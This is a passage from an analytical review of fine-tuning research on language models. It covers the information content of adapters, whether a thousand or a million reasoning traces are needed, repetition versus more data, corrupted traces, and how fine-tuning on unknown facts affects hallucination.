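or 20 kilobytes. A better model can't reduce this, because the facts don't follow from anything it has learned. There are $2^{160{,}000}$ possible lists of answers but fewer programs than that with a length below 160,000 bits, so most lists have no shorter program. Getting half the answers right would still take roughly half the information. With a skill, the first few hundred bytes can bring most of the improvement, as they did for Olmo 3 32B.

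However, 160,000 bits is still short for a program in these experiments. The program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% was over seven times as long and could have held about 60,000 such facts. A result with a program that long shows that fine-tuning needs to add very little information compared with pretraining, but it doesn't show that the model already had that information. The 4,358-bit program is better evidence for elicitation, because the part that isn't code could hold at most 76 of these facts.

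The shortest program for the invented people might store the answers in a table and look them up, without training the model at all. To measure how much information fine-tuning stores in the weights, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) trained LoRA adapters on sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so if a model predicts them better than chance, the adapter must have memorised them.

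They found that the adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, the 8,000 invented facts would need roughly 50,000 to 80,000 parameters, which is a tiny adapter for a large model. Pretraining the network did not increase how much the adapters could store. Most stored slightly more on a randomly initialised network than on a pretrained one, once training could also scale the network's outputs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues usually count each adapter parameter as 16 bits, well above the amount stored here, which is another reason to treat the program lengths as upper bounds.

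Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already tuned, on 2,000 examples of three-digit addition. Its accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%, while the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples. In a separate run, they planted random numbers that appeared only as answers in the training data. Fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit numbers and 60% of that in the eight-digit ones, which hold 26.4 bits each. An eight-digit number that occurred 16 times in the training set left 23.8 bits in the adapter, so about eight such numbers took up as many bits as the model had memorised from all 2,000 addition examples.

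The 193 bits exclude whatever the model learned about addition in general, because Tan and colleagues subtracted the improvement on sums outside the training set. The model could already do most of the sums before fine-tuning. The comparison shows that the improvement involved little memorising, but it doesn't measure how much information it would take to teach addition to a model that couldn't add.

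Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of this general part, which they call excess description length. As a model trains on $n$ examples, they add up the bits it needs to encode each answer just before learning from it. They then subtract the bits that the finished model would need for $n$ new answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

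Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ with the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ that the model had just before training on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose 1,000 training answers take 6,000 bits to encode in total, and each new answer still takes 4 bits with the finished model. The excess description length is then $6{,}000 - 4{,}000 = 2{,}000$ bits, which is the information from the training data that also helps with new examples.

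The measure is meant to help distinguish elicitation, which should require few bits, from teaching, which requires the model to absorb more. It depends on the training method as well as the model, so comparisons have to keep the method fixed. Format can also distort it. A model that has to learn to begin with "The answer is" absorbs some bits unrelated to the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They develop the measure through proofs and simple theoretical models and leave the experimental tests to a companion paper.

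For the 8,000 invented facts, the excess description length depends on which people the test covers. If it covers other invented people, each answer still takes 20 bits to encode with the finished model, so the excess is $160{,}000 - 160{,}000 = 0$. If it covers the same people and the model has learned every fact, the excess is the full 160,000 bits.

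## A thousand reasoning examples or a million

Most of the experiments so far used chat or grade-school arithmetic. Since early 2025, the sharpest disagreement has been about reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, trying different approaches and checking their results. One way to make such a model is distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on traces written by a stronger one. Some researchers report that about a thousand traces are enough, while others find that accuracy still rises with hundreds of thousands.

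### Large gains from about a thousand traces

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 reasoning traces, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000. The model's developer had already tuned it to follow instructions, so neither experiment began with a base model in the strict sense.

Both teams looked for hard problems. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions. They dropped those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models solved too often. They collected solutions from people and from models such as DeepSeek R1, and kept only solutions with correct answers. They then chose the ones that were clearly organised, with long explanations of the difficult steps and frequent checks of the results.

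Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that the 7B or 32B version of Qwen2.5 could solve. They then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. They didn't require correct answers, and their automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the answers in the final set.

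The table shows results on three tests. AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems a year, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA has multiple-choice science questions at PhD level.

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
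| Ye and colleagues | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| | NuminaMath solutions | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| | OpenThoughts traces | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% |
| | Selected traces (LIMO) | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| | Random traces | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| | Selected traces (s1K) | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
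| | All traces | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Ye and colleagues present their main result as a rise from 6.5% to 57.1% on AIME. But 6.5% is the score after training on NuminaMath, which left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. NuminaMath contains ordinary worked solutions, not traces from a reasoning model, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of the kind of solution than about the effect of the number of examples.

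The OpenThoughts set is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek R1 wrote its traces. Against it, LIMO's lead on AIME shrinks to about two problems out of 30. LIMO leads by more on the other tests, but the scoring may have helped it. When LIMO repeated itself at the end of a long answer, Ye and colleagues picked out the most likely final answer, and they describe doing this only for LIMO.

In the s1 experiment, the model trained on all 59,000 traces solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the result is little evidence of whether the other 58,000 traces were useful. Even the two teams' scores for the same model before fine-tuning differ by ten points, partly because Ye and colleagues averaged scores over 16 sampled answers per problem, while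 Muennighoff and colleagues took the most probable token each time.

Muennighoff and colleagues also report results for DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, which learned from 800,000 examples. It scored 72.6% on AIME, well above s1, and 62.1% on GPQA. They call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match this performance.

Both teams attribute their results to elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples a model needs depends on how much relevant knowledge it has and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. They say the task's difficulty doesn't by itself determine that number.

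Ye and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and architecture but was pretrained on poorer mathematical and programming data. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500. Part of the gap between the models presumably existed before fine-tuning, but the result shows that a thousand good examples don't make every 32B model a strong reasoner.

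The original model still didn't catch up when Muennighoff and colleagues had it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer. But this test is stricter than pass@64, because a correct answer doesn't count if a wrong one is more common.

### Gains that continue past 100,000 examples

In the same year, three other groups trained smaller models on much larger sets and found that more data kept helping.

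Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, set out to build the best open data set for reasoning. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of data preparation at a time and training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples for each version. They then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples. The table compares their final 7B model with its three predecessors.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
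|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Size alone can't explain this progress. The last set is only 20% larger than the one before it, yet the AIME 2025 score rose by almost 15 points. Guha and colleagues also changed the choice of questions and the teacher, the model that writes the traces. In their experiments with 31,600 examples, the best source of maths questions gave an average of 58.8% on the maths tests, and the weakest they list gave 38.6%.

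Guha and colleagues tried many methods of checking answers and removing bad ones, but none significantly improved the results. Choosing questions from one or two of the best sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16 sources for variety. Selecting harder questions helped, as it had for LIMO and s1.

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) tested the "less is more" claim on a wider range of subjects, including engineering, medicine and law. They had DeepSeek R1 write reasoning traces for questions from a collection of 2.8 million, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 examples. Accuracy on science and general-knowledge reasoning tests improved consistently as the training set grew, even when they chose the examples at random. For a given number of examples, difficult ones that used a variety of reasoning strategies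 worked better than random ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that LIMO and s1 succeeded partly because they concentrated on mathematics and programming, and that such small sets may not help as much in other fields. LIMO's gain of almost 19 points on GPQA is some evidence against this, since its training problems were all mathematical. But that gain was in a 32B model, and an 8B model may need training on more subjects before it can reason well about them.

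In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specialises in mathematics, on seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, each with a similar mix of short and long traces. They enlarged the datasets by adding new prompts and by having DeepSeek R1 write more answers to the same prompts. Both improved results in mathematics and programming, but new prompts helped more.

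Guha and colleagues also got significant gains from collecting more answers per question, which gave them at least 16 times as many examples from the same questions. New questions are better when they are available, but a developer who has run out of good ones can still benefit from more answers.

The advantage of new prompts is hard to explain if traces teach only a format, because several answers to one problem would demonstrate long reasoning just as well as answers to several. Liu and colleagues suggest that new prompts cover more topics and types of problem, so the model may be learning methods specific to them, or learning when to use methods it already has.

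Liu and colleagues took fine-tuned models from different stages of this work and trained them further with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The models that had been better after fine-tuning stayed ahead, but by a much smaller margin. So reinforcement learning gave the weaker models some of what the stronger ones had gained from additional examples.

### More examples or more updates

A larger training set usually means more weight updates as well as more examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two by fixing the number of updates. They trained three base models on reasoning traces from the training set of Olmo 3 7B Think and updated the weights after every example, so one pass over 51,200 traces and 16 passes over 3,200 both took 51,200 updates.

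The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Every row has the same number of updates.

| Passes | Different traces | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

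Sixteen passes over 3,200 traces did much better than one pass over 51,200 in all three models, even though Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to suit the single pass. For Olmo 3 7B, 400 traces repeated 128 times worked as well as 3,200 repeated 16 times. The smallest model, however, got worse after 8 passes.

After 32 passes, the models had memorised their training traces, with their top prediction matching essentially every token. Their loss on unseen traces had also risen, which researchers normally treat as a sign of overfitting. Yet the models solved more new problems than before. Kopiczko and colleagues have not established why, but they suggest that repetition may draw out abilities the base model already has.

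Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer, because an unfinished answer has no final result to mark and counts as wrong. Olmo 3 7B could write up to 30,000 tokens per problem. It finished within that limit 24% of the time after one pass over the data and 89% of the time after 32 passes.

On GPQA, after one pass over 51,200 traces, the model finished 244 of 792 answers, and 43.0% of those were correct. After 16 passes over 3,200 traces, it finished 781, and 40.6% of those were correct. The share of all 792 answers that were correct tripled, from 13% to 40%, while accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. The single-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions, so comparing accuracy among finished answers probably hides some improvement in reasoning, but a large part of the apparent gain was in format.

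Raghavendra and colleagues found that format errors in short maths solutions stopped falling after about 100 examples. Long traces seem to be different, because the models needed a lot of training to stop correctly after thousands of tokens, even though stopping is also part of the format. A slow rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model is learning a new skill.

These results make it harder to interpret any curve where the number of updates grows with the amount of data, including the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted in 2024. In the NaturalThoughts experiment, the smallest run made 10 passes over 1,000 examples and the largest made 8 passes over 500,000, so the largest processed 400 times as many examples, in batches with about the same number of tokens. The smallest run may have stopped too soon. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on 1,600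 maths traces, going from 4 to 16 passes over the same traces raised its average score from 22.1% to 35.5%.

Liu and colleagues' results are less open to this objection. They trained for up to six passes, and improvement levelled off between the fifth and sixth with every data mixture. If more passes over a smaller set no longer helped, the advantage of a larger set most likely came from its new examples.

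The repetition study also contains evidence that new examples help, provided the model sees each one often enough. With 25,600 updates on the maths traces, 32 passes over 800 traces gave 30.1%, 16 passes over 1,600 gave 35.5%, and a single pass over 25,600 gave 13.3%. Ye and colleagues made 15 passes over their data and Muennighoff and colleagues made 5, which may be one reason their small sets worked so well.

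### What a trace teaches

If a trace mainly shows a model how to lay out long reasoning, mistakes in the trace should do little harm. The s1 result is some evidence for this, since the grader rejected the answers in almost half of its traces.

Kopiczko and colleagues divided maths traces by Qwen3 8B into those with correct and incorrect final answers. After 16 passes over 400 traces, Olmo 3 7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on incorrect traces and 37.3% when trained on correct ones. On GPQA it scored 29.3% with incorrect traces and 23.4% with correct ones, while on AIME 2025 it scored about a point higher with correct traces.

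Kopiczko and colleagues think the incorrect traces may have been useful because they came from harder problems. A trace can also end in a wrong answer after many sound steps, and a model could learn good methods from those steps. The experiment shows that developers don't need to insist on correct final answers, but the content of a trace may still matter.

A stricter experiment damages the steps themselves. In the best-known study of this kind, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), disrupting the structure of the traces lowered performance more than corrupting their content, according to a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Yu and colleagues also describe a study in which only ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Ten examples could hardly teach much mathematics, so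 the improvement must have come mostly from their form.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) cite the 2025 study for almost the opposite conclusion, that damage to the reasoning lowers performance but damage to the form does not. Their own experiment makes the distinction easier to examine because they controlled every error. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, and the GSM8K problems.

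They first sorted the model's real mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. They then wrote a program that put one such mistake into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. In the baker's problem, the program might change 4 × 12 = 48 into 7 × 12 = 84, so the next step would leave 54 rolls instead of 18. The solution would still look normal, with its equations in the usual order.

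The researchers trained 361 versions of the model, varying the type of mistake, its position and the share of corrupted examples. They counted a test problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was correct. Correct content mattered a great deal for this small model. It solved 43.6% of the test problems when trained only on correct solutions, compared with an average of 13.8% for versions trained only on corrupted ones.

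However, some of that drop has little to do with reasoning. In one group of experiments, Misra and colleagues left the steps correct and changed only the final answer. This lowered scores more than corrupting the steps alone or both the steps and the answer. The marking program checked only the final number, so a model that reasoned correctly but had learned to write a different number at the end would get no credit.

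Misra and colleagues then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to the original problems. The versions that had learned from corrupted solutions recovered almost completely. All ended near 60%, and the worst was less than two points behind the version that had learned from correct solutions. A model given reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first reached only 35.0%.

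Even simpler examples worked better. Misra and colleagues wrote traces that each contained one sum, some with false answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After eight updates of fine-tuning on eight false sums, followed by the same reinforcement learning, the model solved 69.3% of the problems. With eight correct sums, it solved 60.9%, but almost all the other sets of simple sums, true or false, did better than full GSM8K solutions. The false sums can't have taught the model how to solve word problems, but they taught it where to put its reasoning and its answer, so that reinforcement learning could reward its correct answers.

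The researchers conclude that fine-tuning teaches form and reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning. They may credit reinforcement learning with too much. The model that had reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning solved 80.1% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so it could already solve most of them, though unreliably. The claim about fine-tuning fits the experiments with simple sums but not those with full solutions, where accuracy before reinforcement learning depended heavily on whether the solutions were correct.

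They also report that accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with accuracy afterwards. This was to be expected, because the final scores were so close together that there was little variation to predict. Liu and colleagues, however, found that stronger fine-tuned models stayed ahead. A 1B model solving short arithmetic problems may only need to learn the format from a few examples, while a 7B model learning to solve competition problems may also benefit from the methods in the traces.

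### Base models, teachers and tests

LIMO and s1 had 32 billion parameters, while the models trained on the largest sets had 7 or 8 billion. A larger model with more mathematics in its pretraining is more likely to have learned the necessary methods already, so fine-tuning may only need to get it to use them at length. Yu and colleagues report several studies in which weak models struggled to learn the complex patterns in long traces. None of the five data studies trained small and large models on the same range of set sizes, so they can't separate the effects of model size and data.

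Pretraining quality probably matters as much as model size, judging by the contrast between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. But Qwen2.5's training data isn't public, so we can't tell how many similar examples the model had seen before LIMO's 817.

The teacher model affects whether more data helps. Kopiczko and colleagues compared maths traces written by Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, training for 16 passes over the data each time. Going from 400 traces to 1,600 raised Olmo 3 7B's average score from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher, but the score stayed at about 21% with the smaller one. The larger set meant four times as many updates in both cases, so extra training alone did not produce the gain.

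A teacher model that scores higher on tests doesn't always produce better training examples. Guha and colleagues got better results with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B than with traces from DeepSeek R1, although R1 scored higher on the same tests. Yu and colleagues describe research that may explain this, in which models learned more from traces that moved steadily towards an answer than from traces that explored many branches.

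How much more data appears to help also depends on the test. On MATH500, Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 90.6% after training on 1,000 random traces, and DeepSeek's model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored less than four points higher. The gap was much larger on AIME 2024, where the same two models scored 36.7% and 72.6%. DeepSeek's model also had a different teacher, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

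More traces don't help equally on all hard tests. Guha and colleagues' final model beat DeepSeek's 7B distilled model by 15 points on AIME 2025. But it scored 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects, while DeepSeek's model scored 12.4%. Many of those questions may depend on specialist knowledge that neither set of traces contained.

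The difficulty of the training problems made a large difference in a smaller experiment by Ye and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on three separate sets of 500 problems (easy, moderately hard and very hard), all with solutions by DeepSeek R1. Training on the very hard set gave a score of 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points higher than training on the easy set. But even the easy set roughly doubled the model's original score, to about 35%. Five hundred long solutions to easy problems can't have taught the model much new mathematics, so much of the gain from the easy set probably came from eliciting abilities it already had.

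Yu and colleagues conclude from the literature that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount, citing cases where more data made results worse. When they discuss quantity, they rely largely on small curated sets and don't consider the gains that Guha and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found with much larger ones. Together, the studies suggest that a strong model can begin to reason at length after training on about a thousand good traces. Training on many more continues to help small models and improve results on harder problems.

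It is less certain whether that later improvement includes new abilities. Li and colleagues argue that a teacher's traces can add reasoning methods that a model would not find through reinforcement learning on its own. Yu and colleagues cite two studies that support this, in which fine-tuning increased the number of problems a model could solve at all, as measured by pass@k. They also cite work in which models trained by reinforcement learning learned to backtrack after a mistake, but models trained on the shortest correct solutions did not. A model may therefore learn a method from traces that demonstrate it, but it is less likely to learn one that the traces leave out.

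## How slowly new facts are learned

A model that learns a method from reasoning traces can apply it to many new problems, but it has to learn each arbitrary fact separately. By 2024, several researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts would lead it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), after first measuring, fact by fact, what their model knew. The model learned unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at recalling facts it already knew.

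### Sorting facts by what the base model knows

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions generated from facts in the public database Wikidata. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, such as a person to their birthplace. Every relation has its own question template, so all the birthplace questions read "Where was … born?"

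A model's answer depends on the prompt and partly on chance, so asking each question once would have been a poor test. Gekhman and colleagues therefore developed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which asks each question with ten prompts. Each prompt begins with a random set of four solved examples of the same relation. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. SliCK uses these 170 answers to sort the fact into one of four categories.

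| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda, but the model sometimes answered Belmopan) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist, but the greedy answers included film director and actor) |
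| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County, but the answers included Louisiana and Texas) |

About a third of the 81,700 training questions were Unknown and about a quarter were HighlyKnown, but the shares varied widely between relations. The model always named the right country of origin for 71% of subjects, but the right place of education for only 3% of people.

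An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. If the reference was "Hubbard County", for example, "Minnesota" would have counted as wrong, even though the county is in Minnesota. The researchers checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, while the others were paraphrases of the reference or were broader or narrower than it. A later check supported the Unknown label, since no model fine-tuned on a single category or on the natural mixture of categories answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

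The researchers could have avoided this sorting by inventing facts, but they worried that invented facts would behave differently. Facts about made-up people represent only a small part of what is new to a model, because it has usually learned something about a subject but lacks some detail. A made-up detail about a real person may contradict something the model has already learned. For example, teaching it that Barack Obama was born in London would replace a fact instead of adding one.

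### Known facts first, unknown facts later

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions from 12 relations, varying the share of Unknown facts from set to set. Each run updated all the weights and lasted 50 passes over the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. The researchers also recorded its accuracy at early stopping, which was the pass with the best score on a separate set of development questions and usually came after 5 to 10 passes.

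The test questions used the same relations as the training questions but shared no subjects or objects with them. A third of the test questions were Unknown, so a model that made perfect use of its pretraining would score about 67%. Training supplied none of the answers, so a fall in test accuracy meant the model was getting facts wrong that it could have stated before.

At early stopping, the model had fitted most of the Known examples (the first three categories) but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. It needed many more passes to fit the rest. An example counted as fitted if the model could answer the training question again in the same words, which is a modest standard.

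To test whether the Unknown examples did harm, the researchers removed them from each set and retrained on the Known examples. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained on the full sets were less accurate than those trained only on the Known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Long training on Known examples alone lowered accuracy very little, so the damage required both unknown facts and enough training to fit them.

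The next table compares training on 6,142 examples from one category with training on the natural mixture. The last column covers only test facts that the base model had always stated correctly.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
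| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

When the model was fine-tuned on only Unknown examples, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and it lost over two-fifths of the facts it had known best. At early stopping, before these losses, it still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, so a few passes over unfamiliar facts were evidently enough to teach it how to answer.

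Accuracy also fell on questions about seven relations that never appeared in training, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations the model had trained on. Learning where unfamiliar places are located could therefore make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

The experiment shows that the model learns to use old facts before it learns new ones. Gekhman and colleagues take the slow fitting of the Unknown questions as evidence that language models struggle to acquire facts through fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't quite show this. The model could already produce the answers to the Known questions, so fitting them required only a small change, while each Unknown answer started with a very low probability. Showing that fine-tuning is an especially slow way to learn would require teaching the same new facts through pretraining and counting how many exposures the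 model needed.

### What each fitted fact costs

To estimate the harm, the researchers recorded how many Known and Unknown examples each model had fitted after every pass and fitted a straight-line formula to the test accuracy, in per cent:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of fitted Known and Unknown examples, and $|D|$ is the size of the whole training set. Fitting an Unknown example lowers accuracy about as much as fitting a Known example raises it.

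Take a set that is half Unknown. Suppose the model has fitted 90% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half, which come to 45% and 5% of the whole set. The formula gives

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8$$

Once the model has fitted everything, both shares are 50%, and the result is

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

The formula predicts a fall of 3.4 points for the half-Unknown set. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. The predicted fall is roughly the right size, but both predicted accuracies are 2 to 3 points too low. For a fully fitted set of only Unknown facts, the formula predicts 28.6%, which is higher than the measured 25.8%.

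These errors suggest that the true relationship is curved, with the damage growing faster as unknown facts come to dominate the data. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced more and more of the known facts of one type with unknown ones, and accuracy fell gradually at first and then sharply.

The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy, but many of the measurements come from successive passes of the same run, so they aren't independent. The formula also can't show what causes the decline, because a model that has fitted more Unknown facts has usually trained for longer. The runs without Unknown examples are better evidence about the cause. For the seven relations outside the training data, both effects were less than half as large, at +3.2 and −3.0.

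### Training a model to say "I don't know"

In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues kept the Unknown questions in the half-Unknown set but replaced their answers with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer many test questions. It was right on 61.8% of those it answered, both at early stopping and after 50 passes.

This accuracy leaves out the questions the model declined. The table, calculated from the published figures, counts all of them.

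| Answers to Unknown training questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by about 7 points. With the relabelled data, long training still reduced the share of correct answers by about 2 points, less than half the drop with the original answers. Relabelling is worthwhile for a developer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. It does not help someone who wants the model to learn the new facts, because the relabelled data no longer contain them.

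### More than a format

The slow learning of Unknown facts fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for knowledge. But the strict version, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining, is doubtful because the model eventually answered thousands of questions correctly that it had previously always got wrong.

The results fit less well with the claim that fine-tuning teaches only format and style. The HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown sets had the same size, question templates and mix of relations, so they taught the same format. If only format mattered, training on either set should have worked equally well. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown. About four-fifths of the difference came from the MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%.

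The test asked about different facts, so practice on facts the model half knew must have helped it recall others of the same kind. One possible reason HighlyKnown facts helped less is that the model already gives their answers a high probability, so they produce little loss and change the model little. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the gap, since each set was six times the size of LIMA's and the answers were much simpler. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style, even though most knowledge comes from pretraining. The result supports the view that fine-tuning elicits existing knowledge, but not the claim that this elicitation is superficial.

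### Later tests on Llama and Qwen models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, partly because sorting the facts required running it more than 15 million times. They also used only short answers. A long answer can contain both familiar and unfamiliar facts, which would make it much harder to decide which examples to remove. They did not mix in other tasks, although developers of an assistant would.

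The largest follow-up, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that built LIMO), again used EntityQuestions. It covers five Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each fact, the researchers sampled ten completions of each of 21 sentence openings, such as "The birthplace of … was". They sorted the facts into five groups by the share of correct completions, then fine-tuned for a single pass on different numbers of examples from one group at a time.

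In their experiments, models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. But the two sets differed in the kind of fact as well as the number. The larger set had facts that Llama 3 8B never completed correctly, while the smaller had facts that it completed correctly 25–50% of the time. When both sets had only facts that it never completed correctly, models trained on the larger set did 8.9 points worse.

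The table shows a set of Llama 3 8B runs that the researchers analysed in more detail. This drop was slightly larger in those runs. Test accuracy is averaged over five groups of test facts, sorted in the same way.

| Correct completions before fine-tuning | Test accuracy, 240 examples | Test accuracy, 1,920 examples | Training questions answered correctly, 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% | 16.6% |
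| Up to 25% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 62.8% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 83.4% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 89.5% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 93.4% |

Training on more examples clearly lowered accuracy only when the model knew the facts poorly or not at all. With the best-known facts, accuracy rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that performance peaks at 240 examples regardless of the data. The Llama 2 models peaked at numbers of examples other than 240.

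Facts in the middle of the range worked best, as MaybeKnown facts had for PaLM 2-S. A large model also did worse when trained on unfamiliar facts. After 1,920 examples, Llama 3 70B scored 40.8% when trained on facts it had never completed correctly and 54.9% when trained on the 25–50% group.

Gekhman and colleagues found that Unknown examples were harmless until the model fitted them, but Llama 3 8B lost about 9 points after a single pass, when it could answer only 17% of the unfamiliar training questions. Unlike Llama, their model, PaLM 2-S, was trained on a mixture of Unknown and Known examples, which may have protected it. It is also possible that the damage begins while a new answer is becoming more probable, before it becomes the model's first choice.

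The 17% also shows that learning new facts isn't always slow. The same kind of model answered fewer than 2% of the never-completed facts that were absent from its training data, so seeing a fact once seems to have been enough in roughly 15% of cases.

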